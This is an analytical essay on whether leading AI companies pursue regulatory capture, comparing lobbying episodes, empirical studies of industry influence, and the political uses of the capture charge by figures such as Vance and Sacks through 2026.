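The policy that comes closest to raising rivals' costs, American controls on exports of advanced chips, was never on a summit's agenda. Anthropic has long supported the controls, and Amodei lists them with transparency laws as a way of preparing for the risks. They make computing power scarcer and more expensive for the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models, and they cost Anthropic nothing. Unlike a yearly audit, they also raise a rival's variable costs. But the American government introduced them in October 2022 on national security grounds, before Anthropic had a product to sell. Nvidia, another incumbent, has fought them, and a gap of three months suggests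 that they haven't kept Chinese developers out.

### How the episodes fit the two versions

In this table, "fits" means that the companies' conduct and the result match what one version predicts. It doesn't mean that anyone has proved intent.

| Episode | What the leading firms sought | Result | Which version it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, 2023 to 2025 | A licensing agency in 2023; by 2025, no approval before release | No licence | Both, at different dates |
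| OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act, 2022 | Fewer duties on developers, more on users | Partly granted | Weak-rules |
| Campaign for codes of conduct in the EU, 2023 | Mistral, a smaller open developer, wanted self-regulation | Binding duties, with exemptions for open models | Both; each expects small developers to resist |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Most signed; Meta refused | In use, and it also reaches Mistral | Neither; the law exceeds what the firms asked for |
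| Digital Omnibus, 2026 | Mainly European companies wanted delay | High-risk duties postponed | Weak-rules, though the frontier laboratories were not the main campaigners |
| Britain's frontier bill | Largely unknown | Repeatedly delayed | Weak-rules in outcome; influence unproven |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic had it softened, then cautiously backed it | Vetoed | Weak-rules |
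| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted other rules to count as compliance | Passed in a mild form | Weak-rules, in part |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Industry lobbied against the first text | Passed without the ban on risky releases | Weak-rules |
| Override of state laws, 2025 | OpenAI and Google in favour; Anthropic against | Congress refused; Trump issued an order | Weak-rules, except for Anthropic |
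| Anthropic's June framework, 2026 | Compulsory tests and power to block models, for large developers only | Not law | Neither, unless the thresholds later reach small firms |
| Hassabis's body modelled on FINRA, 2026 | Voluntary reviews that could become compulsory | Not law | Both, in sequence |
| Altman's forum modelled on the IAEA, 2026 | Certification, with access to frontier models as leverage | Not law | Entry-barrier, if certification is costly |
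| Antitrust exemption, 2026 | Permission for a joint slowdown | The administration objected | Neither; closer to a cartel |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies signed; Anthropic wanted more | Voluntary | Weak-rules |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, 2026 | Compulsory evaluation, but little power to block models | Anthropic promised to revise it | Weak-rules, in part |
| Chip export controls | Anthropic in favour; Nvidia against | In force since 2022 | Entry-barrier in effect; the government acted first |
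| Restrictions on open models | Warnings about open release, but no general ban requested | No ban; open models about three months behind | Neither |

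## What researchers found when they tried to measure capture

Any list of lobbying episodes depends on who compiles it, and a different list might lead to a different verdict. Several groups of researchers have looked for capture more systematically. They interviewed experts, coded news articles, counted lobbyists and meetings, and compared what people told governments with what governments then wrote. They found plenty of industry influence, but none tested it against Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires evidence of what companies intended and what they caused.

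### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people or groups at American think tanks, advocacy organisations and a foundation, and four people at think tanks in the EU or Britain. They chose people for their expertise, partly through referrals, and tried to include a range of political views. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

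The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university laboratories that depend on companies' computing power |
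| Information management | 9 | OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events that companies host with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | The venture capital firm a16z promising to fund like-minded candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write technical standards |
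| Information overload | 1 | Sending a standards agency many comments on its draft guidance |

None of the paper's examples of agenda-setting is a warning of extinction. One interviewee said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as old and out of date, and claimed that people who build AI know there is nothing to fear. Ng had accused large companies of nearly the opposite, stoking fear of AI to encourage regulation.

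Another expert worried that voluntary announcements, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation. Three months later, 16 companies signed a version of that policy in Seoul.

Most interviewees did not think American policy was already captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had. Their main fear was weak rules or none, and only three raised the use of AI policy against competitors. Wei and colleagues advised against calling American policy captured while the debate was still going on.

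These results have limits. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named preventing harm as a goal of regulation. People with that goal will tend to see a missing rule as the most likely failure, whereas start-up founders might have worried more about licences. The experts were also judging attempts at influence more than results, because no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. Since then, California's governor has vetoed SB 1047 and New York has softened the RAISE Act, which are roughly the kinds of outcome most of the experts feared.

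Agenda-setting, the channel they named most often, is also the hardest to observe. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach studied 15 hours of testimony from the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, where Altman proposed his licence, and coded what 21 witnesses said for shared assumptions about the technology. This method can show which assumptions were common among the witnesses, but not whether they came from companies.

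### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles for their paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Abeba Birhane was the Mozilla adviser who, on the eve of the Bletchley summit, had called talk of extinction a smokescreen. The team presented its results in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

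Seven experts drew up the list over more than ten months of weekly meetings, using news stories and earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil. The list has five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure on the market, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

The researchers built most of their sample around the summits, in four steps:

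- They searched Google News for AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain, and got 24,629 results from three periods. The first ran from October 2023 to February 2024 and took in Bletchley and the last negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The others covered the months around the Seoul and Paris summits.
- They kept only Reuters, which an earlier comparison of news sites had rated the most reliable, and only headlines with words such as "summit", "antitrust", "Musk" or "Nvidia". That left 683 articles.
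- They read the headlines and kept 181 that seemed relevant.
- They drew 75 of these at random, 26 from the first period, 16 from the second and 33 from the third, and replaced any that turned out not to be about regulating AI.

The team added 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. Two members read each of the 100 articles separately, noted the mechanisms they saw and then settled their differences by discussion.

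The researchers counted 249 instances, 170 in the Reuters articles and 79 in the other 25 articles. Eleven Reuters articles contained none. The most common type was influence over public debate, followed by evasion of the law.

Lobbying appears in 10 of the 25 forum articles (40 percent) but only 2 of the 75 Reuters articles (3 percent). People who collect stories about capture will naturally collect stories about lobbying, so the forum figure is weak evidence of how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure may be low because lobbying seldom makes the news until somebody obtains the documents, as *Time* did with OpenAI's paper on the AI Act. That seems likelier than the other possibility, that companies did little lobbying around the summits.

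### How far the 249 can be trusted

Before discussing their differences, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for the remaining 35. Exact matches are hard to get when readers can choose several of 27 mechanisms for each article, but the readers were not yet measuring the same thing in the articles where they shared none.

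Discussion resolved some of these disagreements. For example, one reader had classed a partnership between Mistral and the German defence start-up Helsing as economic coercion of the German government, but the team then limited that label to explicit threats and removed it from the article. The final labels are more careful than the first ones, but a different team with the same list could easily arrive at a total far from 249. Birhane and colleagues at least published their disagreements, whereas Wei and colleagues wrote that their coders agreed very closely but gave no figure.

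The definition of a mechanism is a bigger problem. Ignoring an existing law counts as a mechanism, so a company that breaches copyright or privacy law adds to the total even if it never spoke to an official. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this is lawbreaking rather than capture, because nobody has influenced a policymaker. Birhane and colleagues reply that repeated violations can become a de facto law under which the largest firms escape scrutiny. One of Wei's interviewees described a similar "Uber model" of breaking the rules until the authorities have to legalise what you do. This can happen, but only if the authorities give in, and the researchers did not check whether they had.

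Public complaints that rules are unfair also count as a mechanism of capture. An article about Meta calling a European rule unfair would contain an instance of capture even if the Commission enforced the rule anyway.

The selection of articles also raises the total. Stories with technology companies in their headlines are about things those companies do, so the 64 Reuters articles with at least one mechanism can't represent news about AI policy in general. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They may be right that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but they base that conclusion on their wider reading, not on these counts.

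### The arguments in the articles

The most useful result for the dispute over the summits concerns the arguments that accompanied the mechanisms. The researchers found these arguments in 49 of the 100 articles and sorted them into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, then arguments about competitiveness (12) and the inconsistency of existing rules (7). Rarer types included claims that lawmakers misunderstand the technology, that innovation should come before regulation, and that companies can regulate themselves.

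All of these are arguments for fewer, later or softer rules. None is a warning of catastrophe, even though the first period included a summit on catastrophic risk and the weeks when LeCun and Ng were accusing companies of spreading fear. This fits the charge that companies want weak rules much better than the charge that they want rules that keep out competitors.

The list of mechanisms may have skewed this result slightly, because it has an entry for companies that play down risks but none for companies that exaggerate them. But the readers recorded arguments in their own words, so they could have noted a company's warning of extinction if they thought the company was using it to gain an advantage. Either they saw no such case or they did not regard it as capture.

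The number of mechanisms per article also rose, from about two around Bletchley and Seoul to about three around Paris. If talk of extinction had been the companies' main tool, one would expect less capture at Paris, the summit that dropped the subject. But the Paris period coincided with the start of President Trump's second term, and the change of government in Washington could explain the rise even if the companies' behavior had not changed.

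### Lobbyists in Washington

Counting lobbyists requires less interpretation. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a study by Cheng and Tanglis (2024) for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that industry employed 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

Public Citizen's next study, *Generative Influence* (2026), covered lobbying up to 2025. It found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26 percent of all those registered, had reported working on AI that year, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). The total had risen by nearly 170 percent in three years, and the number lobbying on data centres by 500 percent, according to Public Citizen's press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*.

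The 2025 total is less dramatic than it sounds. It includes people who lobbied only on data centres or autonomous vehicles, and it counts someone who listed AI once in the year the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Public Citizen also changed its method slightly between the two studies, so the 85 percent and 26 percent figures are not directly comparable. Only 30 percent of the 2025 lobbyists worked for software and services companies. The rest came from health care, media, finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries. Companies in these industries often buy AI systems or, like many publishers, are in dispute with the companies that make them, so the count of "AI lobbyists" includes some of the AI companies' opponents.

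Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, a record, including $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, while some of the largest increases came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies disagreed on whether Congress should override state laws, so their combined budgets don't measure support for either position.

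Public Citizen concluded that the surge in lobbyists had "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress did not regulate AI, but the president also opposed regulation, and it is impossible to tell from the figures how much of the outcome was due to lobbying and how much to his opposition. That year, the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that the industry had sought, despite record lobbying.

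### Meetings in Brussels

The EU publishes more about access to officials than most governments do. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 77 percent of the registered meetings senior members of the European Commission held on AI in 2023 were with industry, a figure that one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited.

Trindade Pereira (2025), in *Who has the Commission had meetings with*, reported that non-governmental organisations took part in only 16 percent of Commission meetings on all topics between December 2024 and early April 2025. The other 84 percent were not all with companies, so this figure is not directly comparable with industry's large share of AI meetings. It does suggest that such a share is fairly normal for Brussels, which a critic could find reassuring about AI or object to as a wider problem in Brussels.

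Comparisons over time need similar care, because an increase in recorded meetings may partly reflect better records. Kergueno (2025) explained in *New data, more corporate access?* that Transparency International's database, the source of the 16 percent figure, had just begun to include meetings with managers below the top level.

Digital companies spent €97 million on lobbying the EU in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), which drew on a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, or about three every working day, according to Digital Watch's report on the same study, *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU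 considers easing digital rules*. AI was the most frequent subject, as reported in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026) reports a much lower total, €73 million, from a later ranking by the two groups. The ranking counts only organisations that spend at least €1 million a year, according to LobbyControl's *The EU corporate lobby league 2026* (2026). On that measure, technology was still the biggest spender, but banking was close behind at €66.7 million.

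The results of this lobbying were mixed. In the first half of 2025, companies often raised the code of practice for general-purpose models. The duties behind that code took effect on schedule in August, while the Commission later proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses. Counting meetings doesn't reveal this difference, because a count leaves out what anyone asked for, what officials answered and what they would have done without the meeting.

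Heavy lobbying can also be a sign that rules are strict. Companies have more reason to lobby a government that is about to impose binding rules than one that has already given way on everything, which may be why they spend so much in Brussels.

### What people told Washington

Public consultations offer a better chance to trace influence, because researchers can compare what people asked for with the text that followed. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the whole set by type of author and outlook.

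Industry mostly wanted light regulation. The large laboratories and internet platforms stressed speed and competition, and investors in start-ups went further. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Hardly any company argued mainly for safety, the chief exception being Anthropic, which thought developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of serious risks to national security.

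This counts against the charge that large companies want regulation to keep out smaller rivals, since most large companies and the investors behind small ones asked for much the same thing. But these were public letters to an administration that had already promised to remove barriers to AI, so a company that wanted licences would have had little reason to ask for them.

The classification is less precise than its totals imply. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on the type of author about 99 percent of the time and on outlook about 85 percent, but both models could be wrong even when they agreed. Most of the 9,318 comments labeled "civil society" came from individuals, but the category also includes letters from JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

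In *Whose Voice Counts?* (2026), Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues compared the topics in these comments with those in the finished plan. Individuals wrote mainly about what AI would do to their lives, while other groups focused more on how the technology would develop. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a government wrote down what industry wanted, but it can't show that industry was the cause. Trump ordered the plan in January 2025 to strengthen American leadership in AI, weeks before anyone could comment, and he might have produced a similar document if no company had written to him. Carpenter's warning that an industry and a government may want the same thing applies here, although many members of the public evidently wanted something else. Hundreds of the comments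 called AI's use of creative work theft or demanded stricter rules, and some called for an end to AI development.

Individuals can outnumber companies in a consultation and still have little effect. *Lost in Translation: Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI* (2025), a comparison of three countries, reports that individuals sent 36 percent of the responses to an Australian consultation on AI and firms sent 23.7 percent.

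### Evidence in comments on American rules

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory of information capture, which holds that companies gain control over officials by supplying more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. If the theory is right, business comments should contain the most evidence.

The researchers collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After they removed duplicates, attachments and anything under two pages, 2,664 comments remained. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared the citations across types of author, allowing for comment length.

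Researchers found the reverse of what the theory predicts. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil-society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and only individuals cited fewer. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. This agrees with Wei's interviews, in which only one expert had mentioned information overload.

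Trade associations' comments cited laws at more than three times the rate of individual firms' comments, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour, in which a company states its position and its association supplies the legal argument. If they are right, counting only the company's own letter would understate what industry contributed.

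More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil-society groups and 10 businesses, so any risk of officials relying on a few organisations that mainly quote themselves is not confined to industry.

The study has two gaps that matter for capture. Its length requirement removed 10,452 submissions, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, so its results describe people who write long comments. The researchers also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals had not yet produced one.

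Findings on other American rules conflict about that last step. Tran and colleagues cite studies by the political scientist Susan Yackee and co-authors that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and others that found at best a weak link between commenters' requests and a rule's contents. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it had changed nothing in the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups whose advice they rejected, apparently to protect the rule in court. A researcher who counted how often an agency mentions OpenAI or Google could therefore mistake rejected advice for influence.

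## How politicians and commentators have used the charge since 2025

In 2023, most of the people making the charge of regulatory capture were outside government. LeCun and Ng wanted to protect open models, while campaigners such as Amba Kak wanted enforceable rules and a say for the public. By 2025, the American vice-president and the White House's AI adviser were also making the charge, and they used it to argue against binding rules.

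### Vance in Paris

JD Vance made the regulatory capture argument at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He complained that small firms must pay endless legal bills to follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or risk huge fines, and that some block European users instead. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent.

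This is the entry-barrier version of the critique, and Vance's closing question is a good one. His claim about who was asking for rules is weaker. He named no company, and six months earlier OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, the strictest safety bill any American state had come close to adopting. CSIS reported that the companies used the Paris summit to show off new products, and that none presented the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Dario Amodei was an exception among the chief executives, calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Much of the pressure for stricter rules came from campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, which considered the closing statement too vague and urged countries not to sign it.

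Vance also defended some incumbents. He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies with international operations, most of which are large. He criticised two European laws, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. Only the GDPR fits his argument about small firms, because the Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms. He objected to "massive players" partly because he feared they would use AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

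The United States then declined to sign the Paris statement, but its reported objections did not concern the incumbents Vance had warned about. The Law Gazette reported that the American government would not give its reasons. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The statement proposed a public-interest AI platform and observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and contained no safety rule that an incumbent could have asked for. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, saying the text was too unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

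Vance's speech mattered more as a statement of policy. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of precautionary regulation and quoted the line about incumbents with approval. But it blamed the gloom of the earlier summits on "anti-innovation interest groups" that wanted to slow or pause AI development, whereas Vance suspected large companies. Both groups could fit Yandle's theory, with the campaigners as Baptists and the companies as bootleggers, but a critic who combines them still has to show that the companies wanted what the campaigners wanted.

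### Sacks and Anthropic

Eight months later a White House official accused a single company, Anthropic, of regulatory capture. Anthropic's Jack Clark had described AI in a post on X as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). On 14 October David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

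Sacks was accusing Anthropic of capturing state legislatures, since his own government plainly was not under its influence. The obvious example was SB 53, which California had adopted weeks before. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back the law, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But its main duties fall only on large developers, so it is a poor example of a law that hurts start-ups.

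Sacks's wider complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws was a better argument. A start-up that sells across the country has to find out what each state requires, which costs money even when a state requires nothing. But to blame Anthropic for the patchwork, he would have to show that it was behind state laws on subjects other than frontier models, such as deepfakes or hiring.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published his statement, which also indirectly answered LeCun. Much of it stressed agreement with the government. Amodei praised Vance's wish to maximise helpful uses of AI, and said that Anthropic, the administration and leaders of both parties wanted the same thing. He also said the company's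 annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A company growing that fast has little need for protection from rivals, though it also has more to lose if they catch up.

As in 2023, most of the people who joined in had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that he said had invested in the company. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's answer to Hoffman, owned a rival laboratory, and Sacks was a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, instead criticised campaigners, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to write law for the whole country.

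The charge carried more risk for companies when it came from Sacks than from LeCun, because a White House adviser can affect how the government treats a company as well as embarrass it. Nolan reports that Sacks disputed a Bloomberg report suggesting his criticism had fed federal scrutiny of Anthropic, and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. Even if he was right, other companies could reasonably conclude that endorsing a safety law would bring them trouble in Washington. That would discourage sincere supporters of such a law as much as firms seeking protection from rivals.

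### The money behind the warnings

In November 2025 Sacks extended the charge from the company to its supposed allies. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to manufacture public distrust of AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors close to effective altruism, including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, whose Open Philanthropy she considered by far the largest.

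The donors and their grants are real, and so much money coming from so few donors deserves attention. The evidence that the grants shaped public opinion is much weaker. Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research that few members of the public will ever read. As evidence of the grants' influence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so the poll can't show how much American philanthropy contributed to the gap.

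Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the best reply. He told Roytburg that most people who worry about AI are worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. If the donors paid for a campaign about extinction, it doesn't seem to have determined what people fear. Adelstein also thought the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks did, and Weiss-Blatt herself counted hundreds of separate groups. Many of them use similar language, but that doesn't show that anyone coordinates them.

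Sacks's two accusations also partly conflict. If philanthropists created the fear, Anthropic didn't have to, and the case against the company depends on whether it exploited that fear. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic connects the two accusations, though he has promised to give any returns to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

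### The exchange of August 2026

The charge became more common after Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios expected critics to call the proposal a marketing ploy and an attempt to lock in the company's dominance. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that people should be sceptical when someone with Amodei's financial stake calls for aggressive regulation, since it "seems likely" that such rules would entrench his company.

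The Dossier, a newsletter, went further in *The Federal AI Moat*. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, had asked Congress in The New York Times to require audits by independent bodies under government oversight. The newsletter quoted their request and commented, "That single sentence is the whole game." A tie between either man and Anthropic would be relevant evidence and worth looking for, but the request for audits is not itself evidence of who was behind it. Ball had also warned that fixed thresholds would come to burden smaller firms, which would be an unlikely concern for someone who wanted to shield large firms from competition.

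In August Amodei answered his critics at length. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, called this hubristic and repeated the capture charge. An Anthropic spokeswoman called Baker's story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later noted that Amodei had not denied it himself, but Amodei's silence does not corroborate Baker's hearsay.

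Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology and ends in capture, while people "outside of this bubble" think it restrains corporate power for the benefit of ordinary people. He thought both views were oversimplified, because the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for instance by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this.

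His general point is right, and Stigler's own examples support it, since the truck limits that protected the railways depended on the details. It also means that his description of Anthropic's proposals needs checking. The exemptions he mentioned exist and weaken the charge that the proposals would create barriers to entry. Two months later, however, the company's leaked draft bill turned out to be softer than its public framework in ways unrelated to the exemptions.

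Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. He argued that models would have to wait for approval, and that China would gain because it would not adopt the same constraints. This objection is separate from the charge of capture. Waiting for approval would also delay Anthropic's own models, perhaps more than anyone's, because it releases strong models so often. The two objections are compatible only if the delay would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, and Sacks didn't make that argument.

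Kahn took Amodei's side. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, and that although big chains find the rules easier to follow, the public is better off with food safety law than without it. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. But opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model, and health inspectors don't decide whether a city needs another restaurant. The Civil Aeronautics Board had that power over new airlines, and it caused much of the damage. An AI regulator that only judged whether models were safe would be closer to the health inspector, provided it did not keep newcomers waiting for years.

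### September 2026

In the two weeks after Amodei called on 12 September 2026 for a slowdown, writers on the right and the left attacked the companies' requests, but they disagreed about what the companies were doing and what governments should do about it.

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson used the traditional definition of capture in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He wrote that a company that cannot repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it, citing the airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example. Applied to AI, this was a forecast, because the United States had no federal agency with power over frontier models.

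Timothy Carney of the Washington Examiner first argued that AI was not a new case, in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*. A week later Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejected the word "capture" as too mild. He called the result "regulatory robbery" and wrote that industry has no need to capture rules when it is "the father of the regulations". Adam Thierer of R Street had argued that anxious voters demand rules, and that legislators who lack the expertise to write them turn to the firms they mean to regulate. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* repeats this explanation.

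Carney's account fits some of the evidence. Anthropic published a framework for legislation and circulated a draft bill, and California's SB 53 took its form from documents that companies had written for themselves. But Congress has not passed a bill that Anthropic wrote, and the strictest state bills, SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, came from legislators and faced industry opposition. Company authorship alone also doesn't show capture, because Wei and colleagues' definition requires an outcome that is bad for the public, and a company can draft a rule that serves the public well, even unintentionally.

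In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Timothy Noah (2026) of The New Republic treated whether to regulate AI and who should write the rules as separate questions. He called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these positions, his is the easiest to reconcile with both versions of the critique. Acting on it would be expensive, though, because a government that doesn't want to rely on the companies' expertise has to hire its own experts, and Britain's institute has found it hard to keep such people.

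Zephyr Teachout, a law professor known for her work on corruption and monopoly, made the fullest argument. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she wrote that the companies' requests had a common theme, which was to separate AI from existing law. She listed immunity from the laws against collusion, a special regulator for AI alone, and a federal override of state laws. She gave three reasons for them:

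- the companies grew out of an internet industry that Section 230, an American law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits, had accustomed to living under its own rules;
- people who are expert in forecasting and modelling threats often know little about law;
- investors and chief executives stand to gain enormously from immunity, and companies can control a new regulator more easily than an established one.

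Only the last of these is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the first two describe habit and ignorance. Teachout also attributes all the requests to "AI companies" as a group, but Anthropic spent much of 2025 opposing a federal override that OpenAI and Google supported.

Her remedy was to strengthen ordinary law and add safety laws. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and whistleblowers would all be able to enforce these laws, so an industry that captured a federal agency would still face the other enforcers. This is a serious answer to the problem of capture, and one that Sacks's approach lacks. Like Dickinson, she would rely on general law, but with much more enforcement.

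Lawsuits may not be able to deter a catastrophe. Teachout argues that investors won't fund a product that carries enormous liability, and that securities law forces companies to disclose such risks. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $100 billion sold a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage (invented figures), the expected harm would be $2 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss would be at most $100 million. Investors do not seem to have been deterred in practice either. Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned of catastrophe for years, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, as Kahn notes. Liability would work better for harms that a company could afford to pay for, including most of those that the 2023 open letter's signatories complained about.

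### What a company's support for a rule proves

Vance told governments to ask whom a rule serves when an incumbent requests it. Some of those who followed him took the request itself as proof that the rule serves the incumbent. Suppose half of the rules before a legislature would protect incumbents, and a large firm supports 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Three-quarters of the rules it supports would then protect incumbents. The firm's support is a good reason to look harder at a rule, but it doesn't settle the question, because a quarter of the rules it supports would not protect incumbents.

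The firm's support is a bad reason to reject the rule unread. A legislature that threw out everything the firm supported would lose the remaining quarter, and a third of the rules left to consider would still protect incumbents. Companies would also adapt, since a firm could block any bill it disliked by endorsing it.

Rejecting every rule that a firm supports would also leave very little that could pass. By Amodei's account, the governor of California would not sign a safety bill that every large company opposed. The people who make the capture charge in Washington also seldom count a company's opposition to a rule as evidence of self-interest, though OpenAI, Google and Meta had as much money at stake when they opposed SB 1047 as Anthropic had when it cautiously backed the amended version.

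Ignoring companies' support would also be a mistake. Critics who distrusted Anthropic read its leaked draft closely, found that it would have overridden state laws and let evaluators certify themselves, and got the company to promise to rewrite the clause on state law. Their suspicion was useful because they directed it at particular clauses. A reader who trusted Anthropic as the responsible laboratory might have missed both provisions.

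The table applies more specific questions to Sacks's charge against Anthropic.

| Question | Answer that would support the charge | What is known about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Small developers as well as large ones | SB 53 spares small developers its main duties, and the 2026 framework exempts nearly all of them |
| What does the regulator decide? | Whether the market needs another company | Whether a model is dangerous |
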